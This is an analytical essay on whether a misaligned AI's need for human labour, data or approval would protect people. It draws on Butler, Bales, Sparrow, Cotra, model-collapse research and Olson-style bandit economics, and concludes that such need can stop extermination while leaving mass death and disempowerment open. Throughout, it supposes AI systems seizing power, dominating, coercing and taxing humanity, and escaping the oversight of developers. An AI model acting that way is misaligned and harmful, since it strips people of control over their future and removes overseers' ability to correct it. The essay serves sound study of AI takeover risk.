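# Why reliance on human input restrains extermination but not disempowerment

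## What is the argument that an AI would spare people because it needs them?

The dependence argument is that a misaligned AI would spare humanity because it needs something that people supply. A misaligned AI is one whose goals give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what people want. If such an AI cannot get by without people, it has a selfish reason to keep them alive, so the argument does not assume that the AI is kind. The AI might need human input, meaning physical labour, information (data, knowledge, culture or judgement) or approval.

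Samuel Butler argued in 1863, in the age of steam engines, that machines would spare people because they need them. People still raise this argument in debates about whether advanced AI could drive humanity extinct, usually as a reason for optimism. It justifies only limited optimism, because an AI could have reason to keep people alive and still not need them to be free.

### The premises

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

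1. The AI needs some human input, X.
2. Only living people supply X.
3. If the AI kills all people, it loses X.
4. Therefore the AI will not kill all people.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that often go unstated. The AI must know that it needs X, and it must value X more than whatever it would gain by killing everyone, such as land, energy, raw material, or safety from human interference. The conclusion holds only as long as the premises do. If the AI expects to find another source of X in ten years, its need for X gives it a reason to spare people only until then.

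The conclusion is also limited to extermination, the killing of all people. The argument rules out mass death, the killing of most people, only if supplying X takes most of the people now alive. An AI that kept one million people alive and killed the other eight billion would still satisfy line 4. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, makes a related distinction between a catastrophic risk, which could cause ten million or more deaths, and an existential risk, which threatens human extinction.

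Now suppose that someone adds a further line:

5. Therefore people will remain free.

The premises do not support line 5, which says the AI would leave people free. An AI that can kill everyone has at least two other options: it can keep people alive under its control, or it can leave them to run their own affairs. The premises rank killing below both but do not rank those two against each other. To reach line 5, the argument needs another premise, that people supply X only while they are free, or that they supply it so much better when free that control is not worth having. This may be true of some inputs, such as advice, which is probably worse when the adviser is afraid of the listener. It is plainly false of others. A dairy farmer depends on cows, but giving them more freedom would not improve the milk. Anyone defending line 5 therefore has to defend the extra premise separately for each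 input.

### What people could lose and still be alive

People can survive and still be disempowered or dominated. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to decide their collective future, whether or not they live well. Domination is being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even when the holder uses it kindly. The two tend to occur together, but people can be dominated without being disempowered. For example, an AI that could overrule every government on Earth but has so far left them alone already dominates the people living under them, even though those people still make their own decisions for now.

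In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) sorts the possible losses by the kind of power involved. A party has power over others to the extent that it can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. This can be harmless, as in an example Bales borrows of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the team's good. Bales counts power over others as domination when it is illegitimate. Power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and Bales concentrates on one part of it, the capacity to build a flourishing life. He calls losing the power to build a decent life "incapacitation", and reserves "disenfranchisement" for the case where humanity no longer influences the shape of civilisation.

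Disempowerment as defined above comes closest to disenfranchisement, and disempowered people could still live quite comfortably. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. People in this scenario have no say in most of what happens, but Bales grants that some readers would still not call it disempowerment.

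His account of why an AI would seek power over people matters more for the dependence argument. People might threaten the AI, since they could shut it down or build a rival. They might also be useful to it, since an AI that controls human physical and intellectual labour can get more done. But this usefulness is what premise 1 of the dependence argument asserts. The need that gives an AI a reason to keep people alive also gives it a reason to control them, so an optimist who relies on premise 1 has to accept both reasons.

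Bales adds that this motive for control operates only within a range of ability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A system below it is too weak to gain power over people. A system above it has little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger, so it has no particular reason to rule them. However, Bales observes in a footnote that if people provide no value to an AI, it has one less incentive to avoid harming them. He is unsure that the zone exists, because any system able to overpower humanity might also be able to do without people. In that case, the dependence argument would fail for every system able to overpower humanity.

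Countries have gained from one another's labour through both conquest and trade, and trade often takes fewer resources. People would resist an AI that attacked them, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and they might find allies among its rivals. So an AI might do better to control people by getting rich and hiring them. On one view that Bales discusses, power over someone is not domination if the person benefits from it. Bales himself holds that an AI dominates people if it does not exercise its power for their benefit, even though the benefits may be real and may count for something. A misaligned AI that paid good wages would do so for its own purposes, so on his view it would still dominate people. Bales also notes that economic pressure and social manipulation can be means of control without force. He thinks the case for expecting radical disempowerment is speculative, and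 he leaves the question open.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree even if the AI that needed them treated them very well. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky the computers might "keep us as pets". Much of the work on AI risk has tried to make that luck more likely by building AI that cares about human welfare. Sparrow thinks this work misses the problem, because even a well-treated pet is unfree.

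His standard comes from Philip Pettit, a contemporary philosopher in the republican tradition, which understands freedom as having no master. Pettit says one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Because domination depends on the capacity to interfere, one party can dominate another without ever interfering. For example, a dog allowed to roam the house still depends on its owner's permission, even if the owner never withdraws it.

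A friendly AI might interfere only for people's good, but so might a benevolent dictator, who, as Sparrow points out, is still a dictator. On his view, power is compatible with freedom only when those under it can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. He holds that people would be at an AI's mercy even if its makers had guaranteed that it would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions, and the strain is considerable. Readers who take freedom to mean only that nobody in fact interferes (negative liberty) will not agree with him here. He also allows that people might sometimes be right to accept the position of a pet, though they should know what they are giving up.

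Sparrow has in mind a friendly AI that is too powerful for anyone to check. The AI in the dependence argument is unfriendly, which makes people's position worse, and it needs something from them, which might make their position better. People may be able to refuse an AI that cannot do without them, and refusal is the sort of check Sparrow asks for. But the need creates a check only if people can withhold what the AI needs, and premises 1 to 3 don't guarantee that they can.

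### Butler's domesticated humans

On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer and later a novelist. In the letter, which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Butler imagines that machines are evolving much as species do and will eventually stand above people as people now stand above horses and dogs.

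Butler expects the people to be comfortable. He writes that owners generally treat their animals kindly because they depend on them, and that machines will treat people kindly for the same reason. Machines will need people to help produce their young, feed them, mend them when they are sick, and bury their dead or turn the corpses into new machines. He argues that if every animal in Great Britain died and the country lost all contact with the outside world, a fearful number of people would die, and that machines would be as badly off or worse if mankind ceased to exist.

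Butler's letter contains all the parts of the dependence argument. He explains that people will probably be better off as domestic animals than they are in their wild state, yet he calls for "war to the death" against every machine, with no exceptions. If that is no longer possible, he adds, then the servitude has already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but its reasoning is more careful than that of some later versions, because Butler accepts that the machines will keep people alive and still regards the arrangement as slavery.

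Butler also noticed that the arrangement has a time limit. Machines depend on people to make more of them only until they develop reproductive organs of their own, and he remarks that people are keen to give them some. The modern equivalent is a self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand itself without human physical or mental labour.

Butler's comparison with livestock is less reassuring than he suggests, because people depend on sheep and still routinely slaughter them. Dependence alone protects the group without protecting each of its members. Butler responds that the machines cannot eat people. That is a fair answer, but it means that individuals in his story are safe because of the particular work they do for the machines, as nurses and mechanics.

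Butler reworked the passage for the chapters titled "The Book of the Machines" in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In this version, the machines will rule "with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us". The speaker now attributes the hope to other people, who seem willing to accept a future he considers dishonourable, and he sees the danger in their willingness. People who expect good treatment have less reason to resist while they still can.

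A recent version of the argument, in the online essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, uses bees instead of horses. People have a reason to look after bees because pollination would be hard to replace, and an AI might likewise find humans worth nurturing. The essay also makes a weaker claim, which may be more useful to the optimist, that an AI might keep people because they could turn out to be valuable later. Premise 1 could then be weaker, since a possible need would be enough. But people would be less protected, because the AI could keep that option open with a small reserve population. The bee comparison leaves room for disempowerment too, since a beekeeper who cares a great deal about the hive's health still decides where it stands and how much honey to take.

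### "They Will Need Us"

In 2012, while preparing the survey with Yampolskiy, Kaj Sotala asked readers of an online forum for examples of a type of argument he had labelled "They Will Need Us". He was sure he had heard it often, but he had few written sources beyond Butler. He wanted arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity. He separated these from arguments about gains from trade, on which an AI would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them. Trade can be worthwhile even when the stronger party could do everything for itself.

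An AI might also spare people for reasons other than trade or need. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another online essay, treats human survival and permanent disempowerment as parts of the same outcome. Once a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) has a strong enough advantage, it can keep humanity alive with a tiny share of its resources, so slight concern for people would be enough, even if it had no use for them. The dependence argument has to hold even if the AI has no such concern.

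Sotala's readers sent him few arguments that they themselves believed. One reader had interviewed Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, and passed on two reasons Vinge gave for an AI to spare people. The first was that life is so entangled with everything built on top of it that removing every dependency is very hard. The second was that people would rebuild the machines if they all disappeared, so a machine civilisation could keep humanity as a backup. The backup idea is clever because it still applies once machines are self-sufficient, though people would be useful only if the machines were gone. But machines could keep this backup without giving people freedom or a say in how things are run, and they wouldn't need to keep many people.

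Other replies challenged the premises. One reader suggested that detailed scans and blueprints of people would take few resources to store, which would undercut the claim that only living people could meet the AI's need. Another asked whether it would count if an AI only believed that it needed people, for instance because its designers had convinced it that an overseer was watching and would punish it for harming people. It should count, since the AI acts on its beliefs, but the protection would end once the AI found out the truth. The same reader asked whether an AI that needed people might kill them anyway. It might, if it misjudged its situation or wanted something else more.

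The most pointed reply was that an AI's need for humans doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The reader's example was the Blight, the hostile superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which needed thinking beings too and used them as puppets. Somebody else made the point with a joke in which the human soul turns out to be an oracle for truths of arithmetic that no machine can reach. People live on in "truth farms", evaluating mathematical sentences for most of their lives, until the machines work out how to isolate the soul. In that scenario premises 1 to 3 are all true and the AI exterminates nobody, but it keeps people as livestock, and only for as long as it needs them.

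### People as data

Butler's machines relied on people for physical labour. Informational dependence is instead reliance on people for new data, knowledge, culture or judgement. *AI Needs Us?*, an online essay, argues on this basis that a superintelligent AI would preserve humanity in order to keep learning from it.

The argument starts from the observation that a model always leaves something out, as a street map leaves out most of the city. Some objects can't be fully described in any shorter form. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and when the object has no pattern to exploit, that program is about as long as the object itself. The essay suggests that a human life may be such an object. Human society may also be computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run step by step.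 Chaos makes prediction harder still. The essay cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that predicting the ninth collision in a series of billiard ball collisions requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the fifty-sixth requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

If all this holds, a perfect simulation of humanity would have to be a second humanity. The author then assumes that a superintelligence, once it had solved most of its practical problems, would mainly want to learn. Such an AI would not destroy its only source of knowledge about people.

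In terms of the numbered premises, X is knowledge of human beings, and the material on complexity supports premise 2. The support is weaker than it appears, because the material shows at most that perfect prediction is unattainable, and an AI with a job to do seldom needs perfect prediction. The author concedes that a coarse model would serve for routine tasks, but replies that some small invention or cultural shift could throw it off. That is true, but observing a chaotic system doesn't make it predictable. Someone who watches the fifty-sixth collision learns where that ball went, but is no better able to predict the next game.

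The essay also borrows an ethical point from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation of people detailed enough to give useful answers would contain beings who hope and suffer, and switching it off would kill them. This might well deter a benevolent AI from replacing people with simulations, but it gives no protection against a misaligned one.

Readers of the essay objected most strongly to premise 1. One pointed out that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so by the essay's logic an AI that wanted maximal learning would build ever larger computers, and the atoms in human bodies would be useful material for them. The critic's point was that a source of knowledge is not worth keeping just because it is the only one. The author answered that a superintelligence must value learning about more and more complex things, and so would prefer people to pi. The critic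 replied that an AI that values complex and interesting things can make them. Nobody designed humanity to be as interesting as possible, so for almost any purpose that does not mention humanity, something better can be built.

That response seems right, and one of the essay's own examples strengthens it. The essay lists certain cellular automata, simple rules that update the cells of a grid, among irreducible processes. Anyone can run one on a laptop, so an AI that wants events it cannot foresee can have them without keeping eight billion people alive.

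Another reader proposed that an AI might still have a special interest in humanity, because it would want to predict the other AIs it might meet in space and the civilisations that built them. Humans would be its best-documented case of a species that builds AI. One of Sotala's respondents had made much the same suggestion years earlier. But the reader thought that the AI would need real people only to calibrate its simulations. If so, its need for information would protect people only until it had learned enough, just as Butler's machines would need people only until they could reproduce. The essay's author doubted that the calibration could ever succeed, in which case the AI would go on needing people.

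If *AI Needs Us?* is right that the learning never ends, the AI has a lasting reason to keep people where it can observe them. The replies to it describe what that might look like, using the model of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his home town is a television set. Real people live their lives on a real planet, but the sky is false beyond a certain distance, and there are thousands of such planets. According to the same exchange, survival inside a computer simulation would be no better, because it would still be disempowerment and might come with vast suffering and the death of most people.

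A defender could answer that captives don't behave naturally, so an AI curious about human behaviour would have to leave people alone. This at least tries to supply the premise that line 5 was missing, and it has some force for an AI that wants to observe people. But it requires only that people behave as they would if they were free, and they would do that just as well if they were confined and never discovered it.

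## What would an AI need from people, and from how many of them?

An AI that kept people to study them would need them for information. The AI systems of 2026 also need people for physical labour and approval. People build, power and repair the machines that run these systems, and decide which systems to train, buy or switch off. An AI might outgrow one of these needs decades before another, and each need would protect a different number of people.

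### Physical labour

*The AI apocalypse myth*, an online essay, applies Butler's argument to electricity, which nobody would keep flowing if people vanished. The essay is right about present systems, but readers objected that a capable AI could persuade people to build robots and then run the robots itself. The author conceded in the replies that AIs would one day stop needing people, but hoped they would have become compassionate by then.

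In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to define the point at which AI systems would no longer need human labour. They would reach it when they, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. The AIs would have to repair whatever broke, mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new power stations. Knowing how to do this work would not be enough, because if people were still running the power grid when they died, even an AI that knew how to run it might not get the necessary robots built in time.

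In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra debates the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Both use her definition, but Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

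Lee's main reason is that physical machines have repeatedly taken longer to spread than he expected. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't name a missing hardware breakthrough that would explain the delay. He expects humanoid robots to be harder. The human hand is full of touch sensors, and a human body works for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Even after a good prototype exists, he would allow another ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

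He also doubts that the AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the know-how is in the heads of people who look after one particular machine.

Cotra replies that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, which are probably limited more by their software than by their bodies. She argues that companies will train AI on the unwritten know-how of chip production because they stand to profit from automating it, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by reading, doing the job badly at first, and improving. She also doesn't rule out very capable AI systems managing without humanoid robots, by directing laboratory research towards tiny self-replicating machines.

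Some of Lee's evidence is about businesses. The delivery robots spread slowly in part because the margins were thin, but an AI that had seized control and needed robots to survive would not have to make money on them. Wear, repair and missing know-how would still slow it down.

Cotra asked Lee to consider a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled people sustain a population of AIs by wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Lee agreed that something like this would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with people doing only the odd jobs. Lee still thought a thousand people would be too few, because the odd jobs are scattered all over the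 world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1%, and the same goes for telephone poles and crawl spaces. He wasn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Cotra guesses that the present AI population needs tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to count them across the whole supply chain. She expects the figure to fall. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

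Fifty million people would be about 0.6% of humanity. The AI would need more than that, because workers have to eat, see doctors and, if the need outlasts a generation, raise children who can replace them. But even if each worker required two other people, the AI would have no use for the labour of 98% of those now alive. The earpieces also make each person easier to replace. A chip engineer with rare know-how is hard to replace, but almost any healthy adult can follow instructions, so an AI that supplied all the knowledge would need a certain number of people but not particular individuals.

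### Information

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that the need for information would last longer. It compares large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into a single number, and a large model condenses an enormous body of human writing, losing detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants. On this account, people innovate because they observe a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals, and the models spread the results. Without innovation, the paper says, "there would be no point to imitation".

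If they are right, an AI that killed everyone would still have the knowledge people had recorded, but nobody would be adding to it. But they are describing large models as of March 2025, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not discover things for itself.

Research on model collapse, the loss of quality that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models, seemed at first to show that models do need a continuing supply of human work. The main cause of collapse is sampling. Suppose an expression appears once in 10,000 sentences, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is about a 90% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the successor cannot pass it on. Rare things therefore disappear first, and in the simplest mathematical version of the process, every sample is eventually the same.

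In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church builders with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round's training data, performance fell only slightly.

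Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most such experiments threw the old data away after each round, which developers have no reason to do. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. Errors grew from round to round when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data. Replacing the old data with ever larger amounts of new output still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the quantity of text alone does not explain the result. In a simplified mathematical model, replacement makes the squared error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, round *i* adds an error proportional to 1/*i*², so the total stays bounded, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. Accumulation worked less well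 for images of faces, where errors still rose slowly and details such as glasses faded.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in the language experiment. Keeping those stories prevented the models from degrading even though no person had written them, yet people usually describe this as a finding about keeping human data.

By 2025 researchers disagreed about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The team that trained it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer worked on both the Gerstgrasser paper and *Position*. He and his *Position* co-authors conclude that ordinary practice can avoid the catastrophic versions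 of collapse, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

Large-scale tests of training on machine-written text have had mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models on web text, machine-written text and mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, replacing a third of the web text with machine-rephrased web pages let models reach the same accuracy five to ten times faster. Training on machine-written textbooks alone gave notably worse results. The rephrased pages still began as web pages. The study also covered only one round of training, so it can't show what happens over many generations.

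Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in each round as a mixture of human data and model output. With no human data, collapse is inevitable. With some, training can stay stable as long as the share of model output stays below a limit that depends on the task. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. These claims are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have done on the same amount of natural data. A model could fail that test and still be good enough for an AI trying to manage without people.

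The research on model collapse therefore supports the optimist's case less than it might appear to. Old data limits collapse, and an AI can keep that data on a disk after the people who wrote it are dead. A model needs fresh human writing to keep up with human slang, politics and fashion, but without people there would be none of these to keep up with. The AI would still need information about the rest of the world, or judgements that nobody has yet written down.

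For some tasks, a model can get that kind of information without people. A computer can check whether a program runs, so a model can write thousands of programs and learn from the ones that work. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written training data, cites evidence that training on synthetic data restores the usual gains from scale when some signal shows which outputs are correct. It also cites work that found limits on how far models can improve themselves. Farrell and colleagues' account fits this kind of training least well, because the model learns from results as well as from what people wrote.

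Most work has no such test, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains. No program can determine whether an advertisement is good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. The article follows Katya, a writer who lost her work to AI and took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it soon after.

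This is the clearest case of informational dependence in 2026, and it involves very few people. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors, about four in every million people alive, a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Scale AI, a competitor, claims to have more than 700,000 people with advanced degrees, according to beSpacific. That is still fewer than one person in 10,000. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, as bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports.

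An optimist might answer that the experts draw on a whole civilisation, and that an AI would miss its variety. Farrell and colleagues note that large models are least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data, and these are also the first to disappear in a collapse. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page about superintelligence, argues much as the critic of *AI Needs Us?* does that an AI seeking diverse opinions could design artificial minds that are far more varied than people and take fewer resources to run. That argument is weaker if the AI wants to know what a particular group of people would think, because an artificial mind could only guess. But very few goals would require an AI to know that about everybody.

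### Approval

Some approval is a kind of information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Farrell and colleagues put the number of people who do this work in the tens of thousands. People are still doing it in 2026, and Katya's next job at Mercor involved judging whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. But 凤凰网 notes that chatbots trained on ratings became very good at sounding clever without becoming reliable, which is partly why companies began paying for written criteria. One list of criteria can be used to judge any number of answers, so it also reduces the need for people to judge each one.

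Approval can also mean permission. An AI company's executives can withdraw a model, a government may be able to forbid it, and engineers can switch it off. An AI that can't overrule these people has to keep them satisfied, or at least unalarmed. But it needs permission only from people with this kind of control, and most of humanity has never had a say in whether a particular data centre stays on. The AI would also stop needing permission as soon as it took control, even if it was far from self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold power securely while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

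One exception is an AI that wants approval for its own sake, as it might if its training rewarded approval. It would still want approval after it had won. How many people this would protect depends on what the AI wants. If it wants as many people as possible to approve of it, it has a reason to keep everyone alive and perhaps to encourage large families. If it wants the highest possible approval rating, it could get 100% from a thousand contented people, and removing its critics might raise the rating. If it only wants to know what people think, a random sample of 1,000 will usually get within about three percentage points of the truth, whether the population is one million or eight billion.

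### How many people would be worth keeping?

A small model illustrates how an AI might decide how many people to keep. None of its figures are estimates. Suppose that the AI gets information worth *A* ln(1 + *n*/*k*) from *n* people and loses *c* for each person it keeps. The logarithm means that each extra person adds less than the one before. *A* sets how much the AI values the information, and *k* sets how quickly people begin to repeat one another. When the AI is keeping *k* people, one more is worth half as much as the first. The loss *c* covers food and space, anything else the AI could have done with those resources, and the risk that people will cause trouble.

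The AI gains by keeping more people for as long as the next person adds more than *c*. With *n* people already alive, the next one adds *A*/(*k* + *n*). Setting this equal to *c* gives the best number to keep:

*n*\* = *A*/*c* − *k*

If *A* is 1 billion, *c* is 100 and *k* is 100,000, the AI keeps 10,000,000 − 100,000 people, or 9.9 million, which is about 0.1% of humanity. The first person is worth 10,000 to it, a hundred times the cost. With all eight billion people alive, one more would add about 0.125.

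The answer depends heavily on the cost:

| Cost of keeping one person (*c*) | People kept (*n*\*) | Share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 900,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.9 million | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9 million | 1.2% |
| 1 | 999.9 million | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | everyone | 100% |

The last row gives a reason for optimism. If keeping people alive placed almost no burden on an AI, even slight curiosity about them would be enough for it to spare everyone. But that burden would have to be very small for all eight billion people, and it is not small for people who might try to switch the AI off.

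Now suppose that information is worth a fixed amount *b* per person, however many people there are. The AI's net gain is then (*b* − *c*)*n*, so it should keep everyone if *b* is greater than *c* and no one if *b* is less. An optimist who argues that the AI's need for people would protect all of humanity therefore has to hold that the eight-billionth person is worth about as much to the AI as the first.

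That is hard to believe for information. Kang and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on ordinary web text follows the formula *B*/*D*^β + *E*, where *D* is the amount of training data and *B*, β and *E* are constants. Doubling the data removes a fixed fraction of the error that more data can remove, so each extra page helps less than the last. Prediction error is only a rough measure of value, since one rare discovery may be worth more than a million ordinary pages, but this result is some evidence that returns diminish.

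The optimist's best reply is that people produce ideas together. If the AI values what comes out of people's meetings, trades and quarrels, that value might grow with the number of possible pairs, roughly *n*²/2. Each additional person would then be worth more than the one before, so an AI with reason to keep anyone would have reason to keep everyone. Some of culture may well work this way. But for the argument to hold, this growth would have to continue up to eight billion people, and most people never meet, read or trade with most others.

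Physical labour is different again, because the power stations fail below some number of workers and extra workers above that number add little. The AI would therefore keep roughly as many as it needed. Cotra guesses that this is tens of millions today, and the number falls with every job that a robot takes over. An AI's need for people can therefore rule out extermination but still permit mass death. In the first example, the AI would be better off without 99.9% of the people now alive.

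## Why would an AI protect the source of what it needs, and how would it treat that source?

An AI that kept people for their work would have to decide how much of their output to leave them. If it took everything, they would have little reason to keep producing. Human rulers face the same problem, and economists have tried to work out when a ruler with no concern for his subjects would still leave them some of what they produce.

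### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed the population heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army to suppress bandits, and he defeated the large force led by one known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have much preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson asks why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

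Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect such bandits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit, who has a monopoly on theft in one area, collects more over time by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. Because every subject pays him taxes, he also gains by forbidding murder and maiming, and he will pay for public order if it raises taxable income enough. Olson calls this stake in the output of the whole population an encompassing interest.

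The ruler's interest still differs from his subjects'. Suppose he collects a third of any increase in national income. He will spend money on public goods only until his last dollar raises national income by three dollars. A flood wall that cost $1 million and saved $2 million would be a good investment for the population, but he would recover only about $670,000 of its cost. He also sets taxes at the rate that brings in the most revenue, which is far more than the public goods cost. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water and protection. This comparison is close to Butler's and open to the same objection, that the cattle are eventually slaughtered.

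Olson's ruler also has to expect to stay in power. If he cares only about the next year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than that year's tax on it. A ruler with no interest in the future has the same incentives as a roving bandit, and Olson says he becomes one.

### Taxing or stealing

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies this reasoning to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier version of the paper was circulating by late 2025. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed it as a step towards a literature, not as the final word.

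Thompson imagines a misaligned superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. His most direct use of Olson concerns a single AI so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape from it. In each period it can trade, steal or tax:

- If it trades, it pays the market price and gains *E* each period.
- If it steals, it takes everything and gains *S* once. People then have less reason to make zinc, so it gets only *s* in each later period.
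- If it taxes, it gains *T* each period. People get nothing in return, but they keep enough to make it worth producing more.

Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*. The AI would rather rob a ruined population than pay for zinc.

The AI's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. Thompson measures this with a discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A gain of 1 in the next period is worth δ now, a gain in the period after that is worth δ², and so on. Taxing forever is therefore worth *T*(1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI taxes when

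*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is the output it would lose next period by stealing, discounted because the loss comes later.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. These figures are only for illustration, as Thompson uses none. Taxing means giving up 60 now to avoid losing 90 of later output, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110, so the AI takes everything at once.

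The AI needs what people make, but it never trades for it at any value of δ, because taxing gets it more than trading in every period. In Thompson's words, "humans have no choices" in this game. Their output falls if the AI takes too much, but only in the way that a field yields less after bad farming. The AI limits what it takes because of what it would otherwise lose, and nobody has to bargain with it or threaten it.

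Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass the test easily. Unlike a person, it can keep backups of itself and might last indefinitely, so most of its existence would lie in the future. He concludes that it would be a "rational autocrat" and might even have reason to nurture humanity.

However, an AI that could live forever might still expect to lose power soon. Suppose it values future gains as much as present ones but sees a 40% chance in each period that a rival, a successor or its own developers will remove it. A gain in the next period is then worth 0.6 of a gain now, which is below the threshold of 0.67, so the AI steals. If the risk were 10%, δ would be 0.9 and it would tax. Olson made this point about insecure rulers. Resistance that worries the AI without defeating it therefore makes stealing more attractive, because it shortens the AI's horizon. A developer might also train an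 AI to care only about the near future, hoping to stop it from planning to seize power, but if it seized power anyway, it would have less reason for restraint.

Thompson adds that the AI might limit its own power. It could commit to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair procedure to follow before it took anything, and people who trusted these limits would produce more. Human rulers have sometimes limited themselves this way. But Olson argues that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, because by definition no court or other power in the country can overrule him. An AI that people could not punish for stealing would be just as hard to punish for changing the tax schedule. It might find a technical way to bind itself, but people would need to be able to check that it had worked.

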